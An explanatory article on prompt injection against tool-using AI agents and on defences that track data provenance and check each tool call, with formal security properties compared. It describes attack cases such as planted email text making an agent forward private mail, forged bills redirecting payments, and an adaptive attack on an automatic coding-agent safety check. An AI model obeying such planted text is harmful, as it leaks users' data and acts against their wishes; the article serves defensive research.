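# Formal guarantees for AI agents and the tasks they exclude

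## Prompt injection and why some defences sit outside the model

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop. It can search a mailbox, query a database, book a hotel or pay a bill, and it receives the result of each call before choosing the next. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user. In a prompt injection attack, one of those people plants instructions in a web page, document or email, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Some security researchers try to make the model less likely to follow such instructions. Others assume that it sometimes will, and place ordinary software between the model and its tools. That software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any tool call that breaks a stated rule. Researchers can prove properties of these systems that they cannot prove of a language model, but the rules also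 prevent agents from doing some tasks that users want done.

### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) is the Microsoft paper that introduced FIDES, a constrained agent. It starts with the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager.

The application that hosts the agent gives the model a list of tools and a conversation containing the developer's system message and the user's request. The model returns either text for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named outside function with arguments the model has chosen. Only the application runs the function. It reads the call, decides whether to execute it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns text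 instead of a call. Without an attack, the email task needs one call to read the mailbox and another to send the message, and the model writes the summary in between.

Suppose one of the project emails comes from an attacker and contains text meant to make the agent forward private mail to an outside address. The call that reads the mailbox places this text in the same conversation as the user's request. If the model follows it, the next tool call will be one the user never asked for. The attack breaks integrity, because untrusted data has added a step to the agent's plan, and confidentiality, because private mail reaches someone with no right to read it. Researchers call this attack indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent and only has to get text into something the agent will read. Costa and colleagues trust the user, the developer's messages, the model and the tool descriptions.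 They assume the attacker can tamper with outside data that the tools fetch, and can observe the effects of some tool calls.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that prompt injection arises because applications join trusted requests and untrusted text into a single stream of tokens, much as careless websites once pasted visitors' input into database commands (SQL injection). Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before the visitor's input arrives, so the database cannot read the input as a command. This works because the database language has a grammar that separates code from data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that natural language has no such grammar and that developers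 train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

### Making the model harder to fool

Many published defences work on the model or on the text going into it. Some change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to the text to separate the user's words from outside data, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data. Others train the model on examples of attacks, or add a classifier that looks for suspicious text. All of these defences are probabilistic, so they lower the chance that an attack works but don't rule it out. Willison objects that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 1%.

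In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Ten of the defences address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against spotlighting and sandwiching, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising the planted text succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attacks got past three of four classifiers over 90% of the time, and past the most resistant, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The team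 also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who together broke every scenario they faced, including those where the automated search had failed.

These attackers had a large computing budget, and against the classifiers they could see the confidence score after each try, which the sender of a malicious email normally could not. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, since the benchmarks differ, and they still see some use for classifiers against unsophisticated attacks. But a low score on a fixed list of attacks was a very poor guide to what an attacker who knows the defence can do.

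### Model robustness in late 2026

Models have become much harder to inject since then. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, across its agentic safety tests, the model improved most in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on resisting indirect injection in October 2026, compared with 99.99% for direct injection.

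Tests by outsiders show worse results, though they include weaker models too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, a language model judged an average of 19.6% of attack runs compromised. GPT-5 did worse (26.3%) than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). The average includes several older models, so it is a poor guide to the best current ones. But in *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

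Fixed tests still find fewer successful attacks than adaptive ones. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in which its coding agent Claude Code runs commands after an automatic safety check instead of asking the user. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack specifically for Auto Mode, and it worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

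Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would reach about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rises more slowly, presumably because some scenarios are far harder than others. Extra safeguards around a model can reduce it. In a post on prompt injection in browsers, Anthropic reports that such safeguards cut the success rate of an attacker with 100 attempts per environment from 8.0% to 1.4% for the same model.

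OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers still pay outsiders to find injections that their own tests miss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty for injections against production agents, which Reflection is co-sponsoring with other frontier labs. A failure rate of one or two per cent may be tolerable in an assistant that drafts text, but it is harder to accept in an agent that can move money and reads mail from anyone.

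### Enforcement that holds when the model obeys

Deterministic enforcement leaves the model unchanged and uses ordinary code to check each tool call before it runs. In the email example, the software records that the conversation contains text from an untrusted sender, and a rule then blocks the agent from sending mail to outside addresses from that conversation. Because the check does not depend on the wording of the injected text, it blocks these emails even if the attack makes the model request them repeatedly.

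Narisetty and colleagues connect this design to the reference monitor, a component that security engineers have used since the 1970s. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. It protects only what its rules cover. An attacker's email could still cause the agent to write an empty or misleading summary, and a rule about who may receive mail would not block it.

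Narisetty and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly tested these systems on fixed sets of attacks, the same method that had made the probabilistic defences look strong. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. With a small open model as the agent, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack aimed at Progent itself succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This fits the idea that a fixed rule is harder to attack than a classifier, but Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that one attack template against one weak model cannot establish it.

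### Labels, joins and capabilities

To apply a rule about where data came from, software has to track the data's origin, which it does by attaching labels. Each label records whether the data is trusted (its integrity) and who may read it (its confidentiality). Information-flow control means carrying these labels along as the data moves and checking them before an action. The approach goes back to Dorothy Denning, who in 1976 described permitted flows of information as a lattice of labels.

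A lattice, for this purpose, is a set of labels in order of restrictiveness, in which any two labels have a join: the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The simplest integrity lattice has two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from the label on the left to the label on the right. Joining T with T gives T, and any combination that includes U gives U, so a single untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. The simplest confidentiality lattice has public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high), with L ⊑ H, and one secret ingredient makes the result secret. Software can track the two together as a pair. If an agent combines a trusted but secret company record with an untrusted public web page, the result takes the worse value on each side:

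(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for an office, where different people may see different things. Costa and colleagues therefore also use sets of authorised readers as labels. Suppose that A, B and C may read one project email, and that B, C and D may read another. A summary that draws on both could reveal the contents of either, so only people with the right to read both may read it. The join is the intersection of the sets:

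{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If B is the user and C is the manager, the agent may send the summary to C but not to D. D could open the second email, but the summary may repeat something from the first. The agent also may not send the summary to the attacker, whose address is in neither set. For integrity, the sets list possible writers, and the join is their union, because anyone who could have written either email could have influenced the summary.

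Costa and colleagues build two basic policies on these labels. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment or an outgoing message, only if the tool call and its arguments are trusted. The other, a confidentiality policy, allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. The confidentiality policy limits the damage from an injection to people who already had the right to read the data, but it does not prevent injection by itself. Planted text could still cause the agent to send C something the user never meant to send.

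Labels are hard to track through a language model because nobody can say exactly which parts of a conversation shaped a given output. The cautious approach is to give the output the join of every label in the conversation. Once the agent in the example has read the mailbox, everything the model produces is therefore untrusted, and the integrity policy blocks both the attacker's message and the summary to the manager. Practical systems avoid this by keeping the email text away from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses tool calls.

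Some of these defences use labels called capabilities. In classical computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants rights to it. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses the word for tags on each value in a program that record the value's source and permitted readers. If a model extracts an address from an email, the address is tagged with that email as its source, and the software can check the tag before sending anything there.

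### The AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the evidence on constrained agents comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Agents face 97 user tasks, 40 of them in the workspace, and a task can need up to 18 tool calls. A separate set of injection tasks covers the attacker's goals, such as moving money to their own account. The tests plant the attacker's text where outsiders could realistically put it, such as in the body of an email.

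The benchmark pairs each user task with every injection task in the same environment. The first version had 27 injection tasks, which gave 629 pairs. Costa and colleagues count 36 injection tasks in the version they used, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs. Attack rates from different years may therefore be based on different sets of attacks.

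For each user task, fixed code checks whether the agent did the job by inspecting its answer and the state of the simulated environment before and after the run. Similar code checks whether the attacker reached the goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes correctly with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and attacker goal in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. In 2024 the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack.

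The scoring code makes some mistakes. Costa and colleagues checked its results by hand and reduced the number of successful attacks against an unprotected agent from 160 to 152. They reduced the count against FIDES with its policies switched on from three to zero; in some such cases, the code had counted an attack as successful although the policy had blocked the call. AgentDojo also does not label data as trusted or untrusted, so anyone testing information-flow control on it has to decide which data to treat as untrusted. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targets it. If any attack uses the body of an email, the bodies of all emails are untrusted, including those from the user's coworkers.

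## How constrained agents separate planning from untrusted data

To keep untrusted text away from the planner, designers add a second model that reads the text but has no tools.

### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the division that CaMeL and FIDES build on. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can ask for tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns an answer, but cannot call tools. A controller, ordinary software, passes material between them and runs the tools.

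Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it in the variable $VAR1. The controller does so and reports to the privileged model only that the variable now exists. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the output as $VAR2, and shows it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. If the email contains an injection, the quarantined model may follow it, but can only produce a bad summary.

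Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A planted message could still persuade the user to copy private data onto an attacker's website.

The CaMeL paper, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, identifies another weakness, which Willison later described. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and name, fetch the document, and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different address, so the agent follows the plan exactly and still sends the document to the attacker.

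*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that only the planner decides which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch runs. The dual-model pattern provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

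### CaMeL: a whole program in advance

In CaMeL, which dates from 2025, the planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent reads anything else. The program is in a restricted form of Python, because language models already write Python well. For Bob's document it might look like this:

```
notes   = find_file("latest meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's address?", notes, type=email)
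title   = ask_quarantined("Which document?", notes, type=text)
doc     = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. Each `ask_quarantined` line sends text to the quarantined model, which must return a value of the stated type. The planner never receives the notes, the address or the document. An injection in the notes can change the value of `address` but cannot add a line to the program.

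CaMeL limits the damage from a changed address by tagging values with capabilities. A value inherits the tags of whatever it derives from, so `address` carries the source of `notes`. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's policies as Python functions that the interpreter runs at each tool call. A policy takes the requested call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The policy for `send_email` might require a recipient who is trusted or already has the right to read the attachment. If outsiders can edit the notes, the address is untrusted, and the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user. This happens even when nobody has tampered with the notes, because the tag records where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

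The design also helps protect privacy, because the planner receives only the user's request and the company hosting it never receives the user's files or mail. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a smaller quarantined model, perhaps running on the user's own machine, can handle the private data.

Branches in a program can also leak information. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is above some threshold, the recipient learns something about the balance from the email's arrival, whatever its contents. CaMeL treats everything inside such a branch as dependent on the balance, and so blocks the email. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that this tracking has a gap because the interpreter updates labels only in the branch it runs. Suppose a variable starts as "true" and the program changes it to "false" only if the balance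 is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so the variable stays "true" and keeps its public label. A later line can then send an email if the variable is "true", and CaMeL will allow it.

CaMeL checks policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so the program may do a lot of work before it is blocked. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the planner omits the approval step, CaMeL blocks the program only when it tries to disconnect the computer, possibly after a long investigation. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker to search for paths that break a rule. If it finds one, it returns the path to the planner, which can repair the program before any tool runs. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it might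 repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe programs. Checks that depend on actual values or readers still happen at run time.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had argued that Python's dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection make this advance analysis difficult, and recommended a purpose-built language. CaMeLoT can still use Python because CaMeL's interpreter accepts only a subset of the language, without features such as arbitrary `while` loops.

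### FIDES: one action at a time

FIDES has no program. Its planner chooses an action, sees the visible part of the result and chooses again. Costa and colleagues put the label checks in the loop around the planner, which in simplified form works like this:

```
context = [user's request];  context_label = (trusted, public)
repeat:
    action = planner(context)
    if action is an answer: return it
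    call_label = context_label
    replace variable names in the arguments with their
        stored values and labels
    if policy(call_label, argument labels) says no:
        refuse the call and tell the planner
    else:
        result = run the tool
        label each field of the result with the join of call_label,
            the argument labels and the labels of the data it came from
        for each field:
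            if its label would raise context_label:
                store it in a new variable and show only the name
            else: add it to the context
```

A refused call ends the run in the formal version, but in the version Costa and colleagues tested, the planner receives a message about the refusal and can try something else.

Willison's pattern hides everything the quarantined model handles from the planner, whereas FIDES hides a field only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret. If the email tool marks dates as trusted and message bodies as untrusted, the planner receives the dates, with a name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of each body. It can then use the dates to choose its next step. CaMeL's planner could do this only by writing a branch in advance.

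This depends on someone labelling the fields. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which describes a similar system, notes that if whoever integrates a tool does not label individual fields, every field inherits the label of the whole result and the benefit disappears. Costa and colleagues labelled results only one level deep in their tests, so all the fields of a nested record shared a label. They also hid data only when it was untrusted, and relied on the policies to protect confidential data.

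The planner has two ways to use what is in a variable. The `inspect` tool copies the contents into the conversation and joins their label to the context, so untrusted contents make every later call untrusted. The `query_llm` tool sends the contents to a quarantined model and stores its answer in a new variable, labelled with the join of everything that went into it. (FIDES can also let the planner see very short answers, such as yes or no, at limited risk.)

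Later systems refine this scheme. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that sees each tool's policy and tracks its own label. Before opening a variable, it must explain why and list the calls it plans to make afterwards, so it can first make any that need a trusted context. *Flowsh* (2026) uses labelled variables in a command-line shell for agents. In one test, an injection reached the quarantined model, but the model had no shell and its answer came back as a variable, so the injected command never ran.

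Garby and colleagues contrast FIDES, which has a fixed loop in which only the tools vary, with CaMeL, where the control structure is whatever program the planner writes. The fixed loop allowed FIDES's designers to prove a theorem about it, while CaMeL's designers left the formal treatment to future work. CaMeL also tries to track secrets that influence which branch a program takes. FIDES deliberately does not, so an observer who sees which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the secret data behind those choices.

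### The two basic policies

FIDES gives a tool call a label of its own, and a separate label to each argument. The call's label reflects what the planner had seen when it decided to make the call. An argument the planner fills from a variable keeps the label of that variable. If *c* is the label of the call and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the labels of its arguments, the policy for consequential actions becomes:

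c ⊔ a₁ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ = (T, any confidentiality)

For the confidentiality policy, let *S* be the set of people permitted to read an argument, and *R* the set who can read the channel it goes to. The condition is:

R ⊆ S

A developer can use the integrity rule without the confidentiality rule. The agent may then send private data to new readers, but only when a trusted context led to the tool call, so Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended it. With both rules, the agent cannot send a document to anyone outside the document's set of permitted readers, even if the user asks.

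For the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues used looser versions. For payments, bookings, deletions and password changes, they checked only the call's label, not its arguments. For emails, Slack messages and new calendar events, they allowed a call that passed either of two tests: the call itself was trusted, or its recipients could already read the content and the content contained no untrusted link. Adding people to an existing event had to pass both tests.

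The looser rule for payments has the same weakness as the example of Bob's document. If the quarantined model reads an account number from a forged bill, the payment goes through as long as the planner decided to pay before seeing anything untrusted. A FIDES policy could prevent this by using labels to require a trusted recipient, but the policies in these tests did not.

### Two email tasks under three planners

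Costa and colleagues work through two tasks under a rule that, like the one for payments, allows a tool call if the model chose it based only on trusted inputs. In the first task, the user asks the agent to read the top three emails in the mailbox and send them to a particular person as a Slack message. In the second, the agent must send a summary of the emails instead. All the emails are untrusted. The table simplifies the tool calls.

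| Task | Planner | Tool calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Basic | read emails; send their text | Blocked |
| Forward | Variable-passing | read emails into `#emails`; send `#emails` | Allowed |
| Forward | Variable-passing with quarantined model | same as above | Allowed |
| Summarise | Basic | read emails; send a summary | Blocked |
| Summarise | Variable-passing | read emails into `#emails`; inspect `#emails`; send a summary | Blocked |
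| Summarise | Variable-passing with quarantined model | read emails into `#emails`; have the quarantined model summarise `#emails` into `#summary`; send `#summary` | Allowed |

The basic planner makes the right calls in both tasks, but the emails are already in its context when it asks to send anything, so the software cannot determine whether the user's request or something in the emails prompted the call. The variable-passing planner can forward emails without reading them, but a model has to read them to write a summary. If the planner opens the variable to do this, the emails enter its context and the same problem arises. If a quarantined model writes the summary instead, the planner decides on every call before any untrusted text reaches it.

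These plans pass because the rule ignores the content of the message. The stricter policy, which also requires trusted arguments, would block all six, since both the emails and any summary of them are untrusted. That would stop an attacker from making the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary, but the user would get no summary. The confidentiality policy would block the message if the recipient had no right to read one of the three emails. Under the looser rule for messages in the AgentDojo tests, the agent could send the message anyway because the user had asked for it.

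### Checking permissions or withdrawing tools

Some systems control tool calls without tracking data through the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule-based checker that Narisetty and colleagues attacked. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. Developers can put the checker between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent or labelling any data.

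In Progent, a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Suppose Alice asks her agent to carry out the to-do list in an email she has sent herself. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to her Slack account, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. If the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not, the change needs approval. If they only remove permissions, Progent applies them automatically. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if this leads the model to propose a rule allowing outgoing email, the solver classes the change as an expansion and an approver can reject it.

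On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, although Shi and colleagues set it to approve every expansion. The initial rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

But Progent's rules cannot distinguish an address that the user typed from the same address in an attacker's email. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the rules may have to allow payments to any account until the agent has read the bill. If a forged bill then leads the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account, the solver will accept the change because it narrows the rules. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* observes that if a system permits email at all, an injection can still send out private data in a plausible message. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as steering the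 agent towards the attacker's product when the user has asked it to choose a product.

A cruder approach is to withdraw risky tools once the agent has read something untrusted. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a system that marks the model's state as contaminated after such a read. The agent can still summarise, classify and extract information, and write ordinary files, which the system tags as derived from untrusted data. It cannot take high-risk actions without approval. Its full permissions return only after the system clears the model's context or a procedure outside the model declassifies the data.

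This is close to running the basic planner under the integrity policy. It needs no quarantined model or variables and is easy to check. But if sending a message counts as high-risk, the agent will need approval for both email tasks, even though the user asked for the message before the agent had read anything.

### Different rules for different arguments

Several designs from 2026 set separate trust rules for the parts of a tool call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient, so the paper's system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. Content can come from a web page, but targets, which cover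 recipients, web addresses and file paths, must come from a more trusted source.

A CaMeL policy can check the recipient of a message alone, and Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. Fan and colleagues are therefore not quite accurate when they criticise both systems for making one decision about the whole call. PACT adds a standard set of roles for arguments and an automatic way to assign them from a tool's description. On 20 real tools, PACT assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and identified the right origin for 77.4%.

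Roles are not enough in every case, because users sometimes want an important decision to depend on untrusted data. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) points out that a useful agent pays the amount an invoice states and replies to whoever sent an email, although an attacker may have written the invoice or the email. PACT allows for this with trusted procedures that can clear a particular value for a particular role. The value keeps the record of its origin, and the clearance does not apply to other roles.

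*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks both where each argument in a call came from and what the call would do. Just before a call runs, PACE freezes its arguments so they can't change after the check, and compares them with a record of values from earlier steps. It then applies two tests. The path test checks whether untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe effect. The effect test lists the call's concrete effects and compares them with permissions that ordinary code has derived from the user's request. These permissions can limit the resource, the arguments, the budget and the time allowed, and nothing the model writes can extend them.

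PACE recognises protected data by finding the same value again, including in common encodings, so it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up. FIDES instead passes labels through every step and labels a model's output according to everything the model has read, so it would still label the paraphrase as secret.

The path test is also very restrictive by itself. When Li and colleagues tried each test alone on a sample of AgentDojo cases, each stopped every attack, but the agent completed 13.6% of tasks with the path test and 64.6% with the effect test, compared with 76.8% with no defence. In the version they evaluated, the effect test can therefore allow a call that the path test has blocked, and the system can repair some calls without checking them again. Their full guarantee applies to a stricter version that allows neither, which none of their experiments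 used.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, also considers whether untrusted data influenced the decision to make a tool call at all. For example, a coding agent might read an automated test log to which an attacker could have added text. The agent may use the log to identify which file failed, but the log's contents should not determine which tool it uses, whether a change counts as approved, or whether it retries. Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) therefore requires separate authority for each protected argument, for the call's effect, and for the decision to make the call. It ties these to a single record of the proposed action, and any later change to the action invalidates the record.

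The agent needs a typed release to use a file path from the log. Trusted code checks that the path is valid and issues a release for that one argument. The release cannot also authorise a command or a different target. The agent can quote other text from the log in a comment, but CXI treats the quotation as untrusted again if another agent reads it. CXI treats code patches and database commands more strictly, because their content determines what happens when they run. It works out the exact change that a patch would make to the repository and authorises only that change. The permission to make the call works only once, so an injection cannot use it to repeat the call.

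In 400 test runs with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no call get past these checks without the required authority. CXI still relies on people to write validators that accept only appropriate changes, and an authorised patch may fail to fix the bug.

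## What the proofs establish

FIDES, CaMeL and the other constrained agents check one tool call at a time, so a series of allowed calls might still cause a breach together. To rule this out, researchers define a property of the whole agent and try to prove that it holds on every run, whatever the attacker writes. They mainly use four properties. Control-flow integrity limits what planted text can make the agent do. Explicit secrecy, noninterference and relative security limit what an attacker can learn, but differ in which disclosures count as leaks.

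### Control-flow integrity

An agent has control-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot change which calls it makes, in what order or under what conditions. CaMeL aims for this by having the planner write the whole program before the agent reads anything. FIDES's planner chooses each call after seeing earlier results, so FIDES has the property only for calls whose policy requires a trusted context.

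*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol 2026) models the dual-model pattern in a framework called PlanTERS. A plan can query the quarantined model and use its answer, but no rule in the framework lets that answer add a tool call. Control-flow integrity therefore holds by construction, and the proof checker Isabelle has verified the results built on the framework. Dongol notes that CaMeL's own designers argue from its design that it is secure, but do not prove it.

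An attacker can still corrupt the values that the plan uses. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan is to read Alice's private notes and an outsider's email, have the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and send the reply to the outsider. Text planted in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes, so they leak even though the agent follows its plan exactly.

Some plans also give the attacker control even though the plan itself doesn't change. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, the paper on the agent language LLMbda, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies switched off. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two attacked runs, the planner wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool and called that tool, so whoever wrote the file chose the tool calls.

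### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to enforce explicit secrecy. They model the world outside the agent as a datastore in which some entries are public, meaning that the attacker can see them, and the rest are secret. Two datastores are low-equivalent, written d₁ =L d₂, if they agree on every public entry. Let *g* be the function that applies the tool calls from one particular run, in the same order, to any datastore. An agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run that starts from a datastore d₁ and has the effect *g*:

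for all d₂:  d₁ =L d₂  ⟹  g(d₁) =L g(d₂)

The guarantee means that if someone repeated the same calls with only the secrets changed, the attacker would see the same result. A call that copies a bank balance into an outgoing message fails this test, because a different balance would produce a different message. But suppose the agent sends "hello" only if the balance is above £1,000. Repeating the call that sent "hello" gives the same message for any balance, so the agent passes, although the recipient now knows that the balance is above £1,000.

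Costa and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that blocking such inferences would essentially mean forbidding any call that writes to a public place after a call that may have read a secret. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones, makes the same compromise.

The formal support for FIDES is fairly thin. Costa and colleagues define explicit secrecy and prove a supporting lemma by hand, but they do not write out a proof that the FIDES loop satisfies it. They also assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input, but deployed models usually sample their outputs at random. The definition is also looser than the software. It keeps each call's arguments fixed when the calls are repeated, so if the planner reads a secret and writes it into an argument, that does not count as a leak under the definition. FIDES's confidentiality policy would block that call because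 of the argument's label. Garby and colleagues at one point credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference.

### Noninterference

Let Act(r) be everything the attacker sends to the agent during a run *r*, and Obs(r) everything the attacker sees. An agent satisfies noninterference if:

for all runs r₁ and r₂:  Act(r₁) = Act(r₂)  ⟹  Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

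If the attacker sends the same material twice, they must see the same things both times, even if the user's secrets have changed in between. The "hello" agent fails this requirement because whether the message arrives depends on the balance.

Noninterference also rules out some useful agents. In Dongol's Meeting Reply example, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. What the recipient sees depends on Alice's private calendar, so the agent violates noninterference even when nobody attacks it. Alice could add a declassification rule that permits the release, but someone would have to write one for every task. And the rule would describe what the agent may release, not what an injection adds.

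### Relative security

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor (the software that allows or denies each call) but has a model that never obeys planted text. A pair of runs leaks the difference between two secrets, σ₁ and σ₂, if the attacker sends the same material in both runs but sees different things:

leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂):  r₁ has secret σ₁, r₂ has secret σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

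The agent is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks the difference between σ₁ and σ₂, the reference agent also leaks it in some pair of runs. The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send them different messages.

Suppose an outsider's email to the Meeting Reply agent contains an injection instead of a meeting request, and the injection makes the agent send the calendar. The outsider could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting, so the agent is still relatively secure. In the Reset Code example, the agent also holds a private password-reset code, and the injection makes it include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so relative security fails.

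Dongol's Tagged Branch example tests whether an attacker can infer a secret from the agent's choices. In the plan, the quarantined model answers a question about Alice's notes and an outsider's email, and the agent then sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are public constants, but planted text can make the answer depend on the contents of the notes, so the digit reveals something about them.

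| Case | Control-flow integrity | Explicit secrecy | Noninterference | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text empties or falsifies a summary shown to the user | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Tagged Branch: the agent's choice of message reveals a secret | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Meeting Reply: an injection makes the agent send the calendar | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
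| Reset Code: an injection makes the agent send the code | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Tagged Branch satisfies explicit secrecy because each message contains only a public constant, so repeating the same calls with different notes gives the same result.

The entries for the three secrecy properties in the last three rows come from Dongol, and the others follow from the definitions. None of the four properties protects the summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, planted text makes an agent recommend a particular place to a traveller. FIDES labels the recommendation as untrusted, so an interface could flag or block it, but the agent still produces it. Relative security also does not cover injections that make the agent take actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file.

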